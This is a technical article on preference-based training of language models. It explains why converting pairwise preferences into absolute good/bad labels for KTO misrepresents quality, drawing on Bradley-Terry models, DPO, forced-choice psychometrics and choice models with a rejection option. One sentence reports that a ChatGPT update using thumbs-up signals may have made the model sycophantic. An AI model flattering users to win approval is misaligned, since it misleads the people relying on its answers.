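# What is lost when pairwise preference data is recast as absolute good or bad labels

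## How a comparison becomes two labels

Preference data consists of judgements, by people or AI systems, about a language model's responses. Developers use it to steer a model toward the answers people want. In research, it mostly consists of pairwise preferences, in which a judge sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Some training methods can't use these pairs directly and need absolute labels, which rate each response by itself, for example as good or bad. Developers who have pairs but want labels often label every preferred response good and every dispreferred response bad. This is called the naive conversion, and it adds information the judge never gave, because the judge was asked only which response was better.

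### What the judge decides

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers then train it to imitate given responses, typically good answers to instructions. Preference training follows. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) describes the usual procedure: the SFT model writes two answers to a prompt, and a human labeller picks one. The labeller applies a criterion that the developers set in advance, as explained in the documentation for PyTorch's torchtune library. An AI model can replace the labeller, in which case humans may contribute only a written rubric.

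The resulting record has three parts: the prompt $x$, the preferred response $y_w$ and the dispreferred response $y_l$ (w for winner, l for loser). In this basic form, it doesn't include how much better the judge thought the winner was, or whether either response was good. A judge who found both responses useless and a judge who found both excellent leave identical records if they picked the same winner.

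The field's vocabulary blurs the distinction between relative preferences and absolute labels a little. In *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, Winata, Zhao and colleagues (2024) explain that a response's reward can be read as a relative score, but their notation list defines $y_w$ as "positive samples" and $y_l$ as "negative samples". This wording is harmless in the setting they have in mind, reward model training, because the two responses stay paired.

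### Training on the difference

The usual way to turn comparisons into numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden score $r^*(x,y)$, and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$p^*(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big)$$

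The sign $\succ$ means "beats", and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A one-point lead raises the leader's chance to about 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to about 95%. Only the difference matters, so scores of 10 and 9 give the same 73% as scores of −9 and −10.

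Developers can fit a reward model to this formula. The reward model $r_\phi$ is a network that gives a response a numerical score, and training minimises $-\log \sigma(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l))$, averaged over all the pairs. This loss falls as the winner's score rises relative to the loser's. Adding the same amount to both scores leaves the loss unchanged, so the zero of the scale is a convention. Rafailov and colleagues mention that earlier work shifts the scores to average zero for each prompt. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write responses that score highly, with a penalty for drifting away from the reference model, which is the language model before preference training. The penalty keeps the language model where the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

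Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, pursues the same objective without a separate reward model and without reinforcement learning. The attraction, according to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), is a much simpler implementation and steadier training. Rafailov and colleagues started from a known result about the best possible model under the drift penalty, which they write $\pi^*$. It gives each response the reference model's probability, multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and then rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to one. Solving that relation for the reward gives

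$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model gives to response $y$ after prompt $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, $\beta$ sets the strength of the drift penalty, and $Z(x)$ is the rescaling constant. Computing $Z(x)$ is expensive, because it is a sum over every possible response. But it depends on the prompt alone, and the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one reward from another for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is the DPO loss. Write $r_\theta(x,y)$ for a response's log-ratio, the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, and its probability under the reference model. The loss is then

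$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\,]\big)\Big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over all the pairs. Training increases the difference between how much likelier it has made the winner and how much likelier it has made the loser. It pushes hardest on pairs that the model currently has in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the model could degenerate.

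The DPO loss on a pair depends only on how the winner's probability changes relative to the loser's. With $\beta$ set to 0.1, if training doubles the winner's probability and halves the loser's, the loss falls from 0.69 to about 0.63. It falls by exactly the same amount if training halves the winner's probability and cuts the loser's to an eighth of its starting value. DPO therefore doesn't require the winner to be good, or even to become more likely.

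### Training on one response at a time

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, wanted a method that could do without pairs. Theirs, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization or KTO, takes single responses, each with a label of desirable or undesirable. The name comes from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people weigh uncertain outcomes: as gains or losses from a reference point, with losses counting for more than gains of the same size. The loss starts from $r_\theta(x,y)$, the same log-ratio that DPO uses, and converts it into a value $v$:

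$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\, \sigma\big(\beta(r_\theta(x,y) - z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable} \\ \lambda_U\, \sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r_\theta(x,y))\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable} \end{cases}$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\lambda_y - v(x,y)\big]$$

The quantity $r_\theta$ measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more likely the model in training is to produce this response than the reference model is. The value $v$ compares $r_\theta$ with a reference point, $z_0$. It increases as $r_\theta$ rises above $z_0$ for a desirable response, or falls below $z_0$ for an undesirable one. The setting $\beta$ controls how quickly $v$ levels off. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ apply to desirable and undesirable responses. Both are 1 by default, but developers can change them when one label is much scarcer than the other. The term $\lambda_y$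 is whichever of the two weights applies, and is included only to keep the loss from going negative.

So where DPO subtracts the loser's log-ratio, KTO subtracts $z_0$, and the other response to the prompt appears nowhere. It is easy to misread $z_0$, because "reference point" suggests the level at which a person begins to be satisfied. Ethayarajh and colleagues do motivate it in human terms, by assuming that people judge a response against all the responses the model might have given. What they define, however, is this:

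$$z_0 = \text{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(y' \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\big)$$

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which here is the average of $r_\theta$ over the responses $y'$ that the model in training would produce. It is zero when that model agrees with the reference model and positive otherwise. $z_0$ therefore measures how far training has moved the model from the reference model, and is not a human standard of acceptability.

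At the first step of training, the trained model and the reference model are the same, so $z_0$ is zero and $r_\theta$ is zero for every response, whether excellent or terrible. Only the label determines whether training makes a response more or less likely.

The practical estimate of $z_0$ is even less like a standard of quality. Sampling fresh responses is slow, so Ethayarajh and colleagues pair each prompt in a small batch with the response to a different prompt, average the log-ratios, and replace a negative result with zero. Every example in the batch shares that number, which therefore depends on which other examples are in the batch. Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer*, the manual for a widely used implementation, recommends at least four examples per step because smaller batches give a poor estimate. If developers have already run SFT on the same desirable responses, the estimate soon approaches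 zero and they can fix it there. The training procedure passes no gradient through $z_0$, which Ethayarajh and colleagues say "exists purely to control the loss saturation", meaning the point at which further changes to a response's probability barely reduce the loss.

All the information about quality thus has to come from the labels. When feedback comes as ratings, the simplest method Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest is to choose a threshold, label responses above it desirable and those below it undesirable, and give extreme scores more weight. The user chooses this threshold, which is separate from $z_0$. A pair without ratings has no scores to compare with a threshold.

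### One record becomes two

Hugging Face, the company that hosts many open models and datasets, maintains TRL, an open-source library for this kind of training. Hugging Face's *Dataset formats and types* has a toy pair that will serve as an example. The prompt is "The sky is", the preferred response is "blue" and the dispreferred response is "green". The naive conversion replaces this one record with two:

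| Prompt | Response | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The sky is | blue. | True |
| The sky is | green. | False |

TRL has a function that splits preference pairs into separately labelled rows. Hugging Face's *Data Utilities* shows it converting two pairs into four rows. KTO then treats each row as a separate training example.

The labels in this example are correct only because blue is right and green is wrong. The conversion can produce wrong labels even when the judge makes no mistake. If the two responses were "green" and "made of cheese", a sensible judge might well prefer "green", and the conversion would label "The sky is green" as a good response. If they were "blue" and "blue by day, because air scatters blue light more than red", the judge would prefer the fuller answer, and "The sky is blue" would go into training as a bad response.

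The practice goes back to the KTO paper. Ethayarajh and colleagues wanted to compare their method with DPO, and the public datasets came as pairs, so they assumed that each winner was desirable and each loser undesirable. They called this "a naive assumption, made for the sake of simplicity", thought that a more complex way of breaking up the pairs would likely give better results, and left that for future work. For some experiments they kept only one response per prompt to remove every trace of pairing, but the label on that response still came from a comparison. KTO matched or beat DPO in their tests, which probably helped make the shortcut respectable.

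This conversion has since become a software default. TRL's KTO trainer expects single responses with labels, but if given pairs, it splits them automatically, marking the chosen response True and the rejected one False. Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026) puts the library's downloads at 3 million a month, and other popular training tools, such as Unsloth and Axolotl, build on it. Those downloads cover more than 75 training methods, so they are only weak evidence of how many people run KTO on converted pairs.

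Hugging Face warns in its guide to dataset formats that the chosen and rejected responses "can be both good or bad", and asks users to make sure, before they convert, that every chosen response is good and every rejected one is bad. It suggests checking an absolute rating of each response, for instance from a reward model. But the warning accompanies the function that users call by hand, so someone who passes pairs directly to the trainer could easily miss it. A reward model fitted to comparisons also has an arbitrary zero, so a user who relies on its ratings must still choose a cut-off between good and bad.

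### Why people convert

Ethayarajh and colleagues designed KTO for feedback on single responses, which they describe as cheaper, faster to collect and more abundant than comparisons. Users give this kind of feedback when they click thumbs-up or thumbs-down under a chatbot's answer. Such labels have faults too. OpenAI reported that its April 2025 update to ChatGPT had added a reward signal based on these clicks, and thought this may have been one of several changes that together made the model sycophantic. But a user who clicks thumbs-down has at least judged that response.

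Academic researchers rarely have such clicks. The standard public datasets, such as Anthropic's HH, the Stanford Human Preferences dataset and OpenAssistant, come as pairs because the best methods at the time needed them. Anyone who wants to study KTO on these datasets has to convert the pairs into labels. Researchers might also convert pairs when they could use DPO, since Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that KTO copes better with noisy or conflicting preferences, which they expect in data from many different people.

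The conversion labels the preferred response in each pair good and the dispreferred response bad, so a lost comparison is recorded the same way as a thumbs-down. This adds the claims that the preferred response is above the acceptability threshold, the level of quality at which a response counts as good, and that the dispreferred response is below it. The preferred response's label is false if both responses fall below the threshold (a both-bad pair), and the dispreferred response's label is false if both fall above it (a both-good pair).

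## What a comparison leaves unknown about quality

Collecting more comparisons doesn't reveal the acceptability threshold. If a thousand judges compared every pair of responses to a prompt, their choices would show the order of the responses and, fairly precisely, the gaps between them, but not whether the best response was good or the worst one bad.

### The constant that cancels

Suppose a set of scores $r^*(x,y)$ explains the comparisons. Now choose any number $h(x)$ for each prompt and add it to the score of every response to that prompt. The Bradley-Terry probability becomes

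$$\sigma\big([r^*(x,y_1) + h(x)] - [r^*(x,y_2) + h(x)]\big) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big)$$

The two copies of $h(x)$ cancel, so the new scores fit the comparisons exactly as well as the old ones. Suppose a response counts as good when its score is above some threshold. A large enough $h(x)$ puts every response to the prompt above the threshold, and a sufficiently negative $h(x)$ puts them all below it. The comparisons therefore can't determine whether both responses in a pair are good, both are bad, or only one is good.

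*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, makes the same point about reward models. It says that a reward model is "not an absolute measurement device" and that developers should test it on held-out comparisons instead of reading its raw scores as utilities. The problem also arises with curves other than the logistic. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, derive the Bradley-Terry formula by assuming that each response has a fixed utility, that each annotator misjudges it by some amount, and that the differences between these errors follow a logistic distribution. If the differences follow a normal distribution instead, the curve changes slightly, but its input is still one score minus another.

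Sun and colleagues also consider comparisons between responses to different prompts, which are rare in practice. If a judge compares a response to prompt A with a response to prompt B, the predicted probability changes unless $h$ is the same for both prompts. Enough such comparisons would leave one unknown constant for the whole dataset, whereas ordinary data leaves one for every prompt. Developers would still have to find that constant some other way.

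Whether a response counts as good may also depend on the model being trained. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) imagine a dataset whose winners tend to score 8 out of 10 and whose losers tend to score 6, used to train a model that generally scores 9. Making the winners more likely could make this model worse. A record that one response beat another doesn't show whether either was better than what the model would have written.

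### Same preferences, different values

Ethayarajh and colleagues prove a version of this result for the value function in KTO. Their Theorem 4.2 takes a reward function $r_a^*$ and shows that another one, $r_b^* = r_a^* + h(x)$, gives the same Bradley-Terry preferences and the same best model but a different distribution of human values. They write the value of a response as

$$V_r(x,y) = \sigma\big(\beta(r(x,y) - z_0(x))\big)$$

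where $z_0(x)$ is the reference point against which the person judges it. The preferences are the same because $h(x)$ cancels, as above. The best model is the same because adding $h(x)$ multiplies the weight of every response by $\exp(h(x)/\beta)$, and the rescaling that makes the probabilities sum to one divides that factor out again. But the value contains only one reward, so nothing cancels. If $h(x)$ is a positive constant, the value of every response goes up.

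The proof assumes that the reference point $z_0$ stays fixed when the rewards shift, but Ethayarajh and colleagues define it more generally as an average reward over some set of responses. If every reward rises by $h(x)$, that average also rises by $h(x)$, and the value doesn't change. So the theorem applies to a person with a fixed standard, but not to someone who judges each answer against the answers they would expect to that prompt. For that person, "good" means better than average for the prompt, and many comparisons on one prompt could in principle show which responses are good. A single pair couldn't, since both of its responses might be above the average.

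Even if $h(x)$ leaves the best model unchanged, it can matter for KTO, which depends on the labels. A shift in $h(x)$ can move a response across the threshold and so reverse the update it should receive. DPO avoids this problem because it uses only differences.

Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that the theorem may help explain why KTO's lead over DPO was larger when humans judged than when GPT-4 did. If so, the cause must be the shape of KTO's loss. They made KTO's labels from the same comparisons that DPO used, so the labels couldn't contain the missing constant.

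### Two prompts that look the same

Suppose prompt A has responses worth 8 and 6, prompt B has responses worth 4 and 2, and a response is good if it is worth more than 5. Both gaps are 2, so the better response wins with probability $\sigma(2) \approx 0.88$ on either prompt. If the better response does win each time, the naive conversion gives these labels:

| Prompt | Worth of response | Correct label | Label from naive conversion |
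|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | Good | Good |
| A | 6 | Good | Bad |
| B | 4 | Bad | Good |
| B | 2 | Bad | Bad |

Two of the four labels are wrong, and they rank the response worth 4 above the one worth 6. At the first step of KTO training, with the default weights, the response worth 4 gets the same upward weight as the one worth 8, and the response worth 6 gets the same downward weight as the one worth 2.

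A cleverer rule wouldn't help if it used only the comparisons. Adding 4 to both scores on prompt B turns them into 8 and 6, so the two prompts produce the same data and any such rule has to treat them alike. Calling every response good mislabels the 4 and the 2, and calling every response bad mislabels the 8 and the 6. Calling winners bad and losers good also makes two mistakes. Doing better requires information from outside the comparison, such as ratings from someone who has read the responses.

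The labels keep the correct order within each prompt, and a model never has to choose between an answer to prompt A and an answer to prompt B. Under some conditions, that order is enough for training to work. The example shows only that the labels are wrong as statements about quality.

### How many labels would be wrong

A simple calculation gives a feel for the numbers. Assume that each response is acceptable with probability $p$, independently of the other response in the pair, and that a good response always beats a bad one. Then:

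- With probability $p^2$ both responses are good, and the loser's label is wrong.
- With probability $(1-p)^2$ both are bad, and the winner's label is wrong.
- With probability $2p(1-p)$ one is good and one is bad, and both labels are right.

Each both-good or both-bad pair has one wrong label out of two, so the share of wrong labels is

$$\frac{p^2 + (1-p)^2}{2} = \frac{1}{2} - p(1-p)$$

This share is never below 25%, which it reaches at $p = 0.5$. It approaches 50% when nearly all the responses are good or nearly all are bad. The errors also move from one label to the other as $p$ changes:

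| Chance a response is acceptable | Share of all labels wrong | Share of "good" labels wrong | Share of "bad" labels wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 41% | 81% | 1% |
| 0.3 | 29% | 49% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.7 | 29% | 9% | 49% |
| 0.9 | 41% | 1% | 81% |

If a strong model's responses are acceptable 90% of the time, about four in five of the "bad" labels would go to acceptable responses. Labelling every response good would be wrong only 10% of the time, but it would be useless for telling better responses from worse ones. This is a reason not to treat label accuracy as a measure of how well training will go.

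Independence is probably too generous an assumption. Some prompts are easy and some are hard, and the two responses in a pair often come from the same model, so they will tend to be good together or bad together. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the acceptability of the two responses, the share of wrong labels becomes

$$\frac{1}{2} - p(1-p)(1-\rho)$$

A positive correlation $\rho$ between the acceptability of the two responses raises the share of wrong labels. With $p = 0.5$, the share is 25% when $\rho = 0$ and 37.5% when $\rho = 0.5$. If half the prompts in a dataset are easy ($p = 0.9$) and half are hard ($p = 0.1$), half the responses are still acceptable overall, but 41% of the labels are wrong. Developers can lower the correlation by pairing a strong response with a weak one.

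Judges' mistakes add more wrong labels. If a bad response beats a good one in a tenth of the mixed pairs, both labels in those pairs are wrong, and the share of wrong labels at $p = 0.5$ with no correlation rises from 25% to 30%. All of these figures illustrate the arithmetic and aren't estimates for any real dataset. An estimate would require measuring how often both responses are bad or both are good.

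### The opponent, the gap and the ties

The conversion also drops information that the comparisons did contain, including which response was compared with which. The response worth 6 wins about 12% of the time against the 8 and would win about 98% of the time against a response worth 2, so its label depends mostly on its opponent. If it met both, it would probably be labeled "bad" once and "good" once. Someone reading the separate rows couldn't tell that the "bad" came from a strong opponent and the "good" from a weak one.

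With enough comparisons, differences between opponents average out. Sun and colleagues give the example of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. It had matched 130 models in more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. In ordinary preference data, however, each response usually appears in one comparison, so its label is based on one result against one opponent.

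The size of the quality gap disappears as well. A single choice doesn't record it, but a reward model fitted to many choices can estimate it, since larger gaps produce more consistent winners. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) shows pairs from Anthropic's HH dataset with an average gap of almost zero across ten reward models trained by other researchers. In one pair, the user asks for help with an outdoor running routine. The preferred response asks what kind of running the user is interested in, and the dispreferred response asks what kind of program the user wants. The average gap was 0.0027, with a standard deviation of 0.22. The naive conversion would label the first question good and the second bad, the same labels it would give a correct answer and a dangerous one.

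Many judges would call that pair a tie, if the form let them. Liu and colleagues use a 1967 extension of the Bradley-Terry model by P. V. Rao and L. L. Kupper, in which the first response wins with probability

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r^*(x,y_1)}}{e^{r^*(x,y_1)} + \theta\, e^{r^*(x,y_2)}}$$

$\theta$ is at least 1, and larger values make ties more common. At $\theta = 1$ there are no ties and the formula is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. Liu and colleagues assume that judges who aren't allowed to declare a tie pick a winner at random. They prove that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to those forced choices underestimates the gap between responses. For example, when $\theta = 3$, two equally good responses tie half the time, and the fitted model estimates a true gap of 2 as about 1.6.

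This bias is already in the data before anyone converts it, and it affects DPO too. But DPO keeps a forced tie as a small contribution to the difference between two responses, whereas the conversion labels one response good and the other bad. The evidence that recording ties improves training is weaker than the proof, because Liu and colleagues had no large set of human judgements with ties and used language models to label them. Recording ties also wouldn't locate the threshold between good and bad, because the chance of a tie depends only on the difference between the scores, so two excellent responses and two terrible ones can tie equally often.

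### The same mistake in personality tests

Psychologists met this problem decades earlier. Many personality questionnaires ask people to choose between statements, because self-ratings are hard to compare when some people agree with everything and others avoid the ends of the scale. *How IRT Can Solve Problems of Ipsative Data in Forced-Choice Questionnaires* (Brown and Maydeu-Olivares, 2012) gives a typical block of four statements, about relaxing easily, being careful over detail, enjoying work with others and setting high personal standards. The respondent marks the statement most like them and the one least like them. Traditional scoring gives 2 points to the trait behind the "most like" statement, 0 to the trait behind the "least like" statement, and 1 to each of the other two traits.

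Everyone therefore gets 4 points per block and the same total on the whole test, so nobody can score high on every trait or low on every trait. Psychologists call such scores ipsative, a term Raymond Cattell introduced in 1944 for scores that are relative to a person's other scores. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares cite an example from Hicks (1970): a group of scientists might get a low average score for aesthetic interests because their score for theoretical interests is very high. That wouldn't mean they care less about beauty than other people do. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares blame the scoring, which "treats relative rankings as if they were absolute ratings".

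*An Analytical and Empirical Examination of Some Properties of Ipsative Measures* (Clemans, 1966) gives an invented example that closely matches the two prompts above. One person scores 58 on an attribute and another scores 50. The first person scores above 60 on two other attributes, while the second scores 50 or below on all the others. Clemans then makes the scores ipsative by shifting each person's scores so that they add up to 100. The first person now has 23.5 on the attribute and the second has 29.2, so their order is reversed, just as the conversion put the 4 above the 6.

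The naive conversion is ipsative scoring with two items per block, because each prompt gets one "good" and one "bad" regardless of the responses' quality. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares explain that when a test has $k$ scales with equal variances, ipsative scoring forces the average correlation between them to be $-1/(k-1)$. With 30 scales this is about −0.03, which does little harm, and several researchers have found that long, carefully designed tests rank people in much the same order as ordinary ratings do. A pair of responses is the worst case, equivalent to two scales with a correlation of −1. Their labels are always opposite, even though their quality may well be positively correlated.

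*It's All Relative*, a meta-analysis of 49 samples, compared forced-choice measures with matched measures in which people respond to one item at a time. Correlations among the forced-choice scales were meaningfully lower. The degree of ipsativity also varied considerably, so knowing that a test is forced-choice isn't enough to tell how badly it distorts scores.

### What better models of choice recover

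Later statistical models can get much more out of forced choices. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares (2011), in *Item Response Modeling of Forced-Choice Questionnaires*, introduced one based on the psychologist Louis Thurstone's idea that people choose whichever item has the higher psychological value, or utility, for them. The utility of statement $i$ is $t_i = \mu_i + \lambda_i \eta + \varepsilon_i$. Here $\eta$ is the person's level of a trait, $\lambda_i$ is the statement's loading, which says how strongly the trait affects its appeal, $\mu_i$ is its average appeal, and $\varepsilon_i$ is random error. When a person compares two statements about the same trait, the difference is

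$$t_i - t_k = (\mu_i - \mu_k) + (\lambda_i - \lambda_k)\,\eta + (\varepsilon_i - \varepsilon_k)$$

Adding a constant to both utilities still doesn't change the comparison, a result that Brown (2016), in *Item Response Models for Forced-Choice Questionnaires*, credits to Böckenholt (2004). But the difference between the utilities depends on the trait $\eta$ unless the two statements have the same loading, in which case $\eta$ cancels. For example, orderliness makes "I keep my paperwork in order" more appealing and "My paperwork is always in disarray" less so, so a person's choice between them gives information about how orderly they are. When statements measure different traits, the model needs several blocks, and the loadings must differ within at least one of them.

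These models recover where a person stands on a trait by assuming that the statements work the same way for everyone and by combining many answers from each person. They don't recover whether a person would accept any particular statement, which is the equivalent of labelling a response good or bad. Ordinary preference data also lacks the repeated measurements that the method needs. It usually has one comparison per response, and no known loadings connect the responses to the overall level of quality on a prompt.

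Brown also describes a model by Andrich (1989) that makes the missing information easy to see. In this model, a person first accepts or rejects each item separately. If they accept only one, they choose it. If they accept both or reject both, the form doesn't allow that answer, so they reconsider until they accept exactly one. With logistic acceptance probabilities, the resulting choices follow the Bradley-Terry model.

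Relative to the threshold of 5, the responses to prompt A score 3 and 1, and those to prompt B score −1 and −3. About 70% of the time, the judge's first reaction is to accept both responses on prompt A and to reject both on prompt B. After the forced reconsideration, the better response wins 88% of the time on each prompt.

### Letting the judge choose neither

Economists and market researchers avoid the problem by letting people in their surveys reject every option. A survey about cinema tickets, for instance, may offer "none" alongside the films. *Decision Conflict, Choice Deferral and Power Logit* (2020) calls this an outside option. It has no attributes such as price or running time, but the standard logit model of choice can include its value to the person along with the values of the films.

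Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, apply the idea to language models by letting judges reject all the responses. They treat the value of rejection as a threshold $C(x)$ that depends on the prompt, since people may tolerate small errors in a story that they wouldn't tolerate in a factual answer. Each response then has a score $R(x,y)$, its utility minus $C(x)$, and the judge picks response $i$ out of $J$ responses with probability

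$$\frac{e^{R(x,y_i)}}{1 + \sum_{j=1}^{J} e^{R(x,y_j)}}$$

The 1 in the denominator represents the rejection option, whose score is zero. This fixes the zero of the scale, because adding a constant to every $R$ now changes how often judges reject everything. Responses with positive scores are acceptable, and those with negative scores aren't. In the two-prompt example, judges would reject both responses about 4% of the time on prompt A and about 71% of the time on prompt B. Judges who did pick a response would still choose the better one 88% of the time on both prompts, so the ranking information is intact.

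The method assumes that the random errors in the judge's utilities are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, which implies that the relative chances of choosing either of two responses don't depend on the other options. Rho and Lee think this is tolerable for responses to a single prompt. They also warn against rebalancing the data to make rejections as common as other choices. If developers discarded rejections until their share fell from 40% to 20%, and the shares of two responses rose from 30% to 40% each, every score would rise by about 1, and some unacceptable responses would appear acceptable.

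When Rho and Lee turn their evaluation data into good and bad examples, they label a chosen response good, and if the judge rejected every response, they label them all bad. They leave a response that lost to another unlabeled, rather than labeling it bad as the naive conversion would, because the judge never said whether it was acceptable.

Some surveys instead force a choice and then ask whether the person would really buy the item they chose. This keeps a comparison from every respondent, including those who like nothing on offer. In preference data, a judge who picks a winner and then calls it unacceptable has in effect rejected both responses. If the judge calls the winner acceptable, the loser could still be acceptable or unacceptable, and only a separate question about the loser would settle which.

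## Why labels made from pairs can still recover the ranking

Many labels from the naive conversion are wrong about quality, but training on them can still teach a model which of two responses is better. Training on each pair pushes the preferred response up and the dispreferred one down. If the two pushes are equally strong, they move the responses apart in the right direction, even when both are good or both are bad.

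### When splitting a pair loses nothing

Suppose KTO's value function were a straight line instead of an S-shaped curve, and both weights were 1. The values of the two rows made from one pair would add up to

$$\beta\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - z_0\big) + \beta\big(z_0 - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big) = \beta\big[r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big]$$

If the loss were linear, the reference point $z_0$ would cancel between the two rows made from a pair, leaving the difference that appears inside the DPO loss. The two rows may land in different batches with different estimates of $z_0$, but this wouldn't change the gradient, because training passes no gradient through $z_0$ and a linear loss has the same slope everywhere. Splitting the pairs would therefore give the same training signal as a linear loss on intact pairs.

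Real KTO behaves this way at its first step, when the S-curve has the same slope for every row because the model hasn't moved yet. If the step includes both halves of each pair and the weights are equal, KTO moves the model in exactly the same direction as DPO, but half as far. In the earlier two-prompt example, the conversion wrongly labels the response worth 6 bad and the one worth 4 good, but DPO's first step also pushes the 6 down and the 4 up, so at that point the wrong labels do no more harm than intact pairs would.

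A linear loss soon becomes impractical because it keeps rewarding the model for making the dispreferred response ever less likely. When Ethayarajh and colleagues tried it, the model scored 6.1 on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, against 52.6 with standard KTO. A linear loss with a cut-off may do better. In *RePO*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that a ReLU, a function that slopes in a straight line on one side of a point and is flat on the other, can train models on pairs without DPO's sigmoid weighting or explicit regularisation. But their function applies to the margin between the two responses, which a trainer can't compute from one row.

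KTO's S-curve works on single rows but loses the cancellation. The push on a row is proportional to $\sigma(1-\sigma)$, with $\sigma$ evaluated at $\beta(r_\theta - z_0)$. This product is 0.25 in the middle of the curve, 0.105 two units away and 0.018 four units away. Suppose training has brought $\beta r_\theta$ to 2 for the preferred response and −2 for the dispreferred one. If $z_0$ is zero, both pushes are 0.105 and they balance. If $\beta z_0$ is 2, the upward push is 0.25 and the downward push is 0.018, about fourteen times weaker, so the pair mostly trains the model to make the preferred response more likely, whatever its quality.

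Unequal weights have a similar effect even with a straight line. Leaving out the common factor $\beta$, the sum becomes

$$\lambda_U\big[r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big] + (\lambda_D - \lambda_U)\big[r_\theta(x,y_w) - z_0\big]$$

The second term depends only on the preferred response. When both responses in a pair are bad and $\lambda_D$ is above $\lambda_U$, this term adds to the upward push on a bad response. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving the desirable examples between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of the undesirable ones. At the top of that range, with complete pairs, a third of the upward push comes from the second term.

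Discarding half of each pair does less damage if the choice is random. Under a linear loss, the average push keeps its direction and only becomes smaller and noisier. Discarding by label is much worse. If developers keep only the winners, the linear loss just makes them more likely, much as SFT would. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, calculated how far SFT on winners can go when both responses come from the same starting model. A model that learned the distribution of winners perfectly would beat the starting model with probability

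$$0.5 + 2\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{Var}_y\, q(x,y)\big]$$

where $q(x,y)$ is a response's average chance of beating another response from the starting model. If judges agree on a strict ranking of a large number of responses, the variance is 1/12 and the win rate is 67%. If all the responses are equally good, it stays at 50%.

### A bound on the DPO loss

A related loss comes with a guarantee that covers the whole of training. Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, treat the language model as a classifier that should output 1 for a good response and 0 for a bad one. The classifier's score is $R = \beta r_\theta$, and its loss is cross-entropy, the standard loss for yes-or-no predictions. For every pair,

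$$-\log\sigma(R_w - R_l) \;<\; -\log\sigma(R_w) - \log\sigma(-R_l)$$

The left side is the DPO loss and the right side is the cross-entropy loss on the two labels. The proof is short. Writing out $\sigma$ turns the right side into the logarithm of a product:

$$\log\big[(1+e^{-R_w})(1+e^{R_l})\big] = \log\big[1 + e^{-(R_w-R_l)} + e^{-R_w} + e^{R_l}\big]$$

The first two terms in the last bracket give the DPO loss, and the other two are positive, so a model with a very low loss on the labels must also have a low DPO loss.

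A low DPO loss doesn't guarantee a low loss on the labels. If the preferred response scores 3 and the dispreferred one scores 2, the order is right and the DPO loss is 0.31, but the loss on the labels is 2.18 because the response labelled bad has a high score. Jung and colleagues subtract a constant $\delta$ from every score to reduce this problem. The loss on the labels is an upper bound on the DPO loss for any $\delta$, and the gap between them is smallest when $\delta$ is halfway between the pair's two scores. In this example, that makes $\delta$ 2.5 and reduces the loss on the labels to 0.95.

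With that choice of $\delta$, the loss depends only on $R_w - R_l$, so it is a pairwise loss again. But finding the halfway point requires knowing which two responses belong together. Jung and colleagues' method, Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO), instead shifts every score by one running average for the whole dataset, halfway between the mean scores of the good and bad examples. This centres the scores overall but can't correct for a prompt whose responses both score high. In their tests on complete pairs, plain cross-entropy did worse than DPO. Adding the shift clearly improved the results, and the shifted version did better than DPO in two of the four combinations of model and dataset.

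The proof also requires the good and bad examples to come from the same prompts. Real thumbs-up and thumbs-down data often doesn't meet this condition. Jung and colleagues give the example of a model that writes well but codes badly, so its good labels would come mostly from writing prompts and its bad labels mostly from coding prompts. BCO reweights the bad examples to compensate. Complete converted pairs meet the condition automatically because each prompt supplies one good label and one bad label, so in this respect they fit the theory better than genuine absolute labels do.

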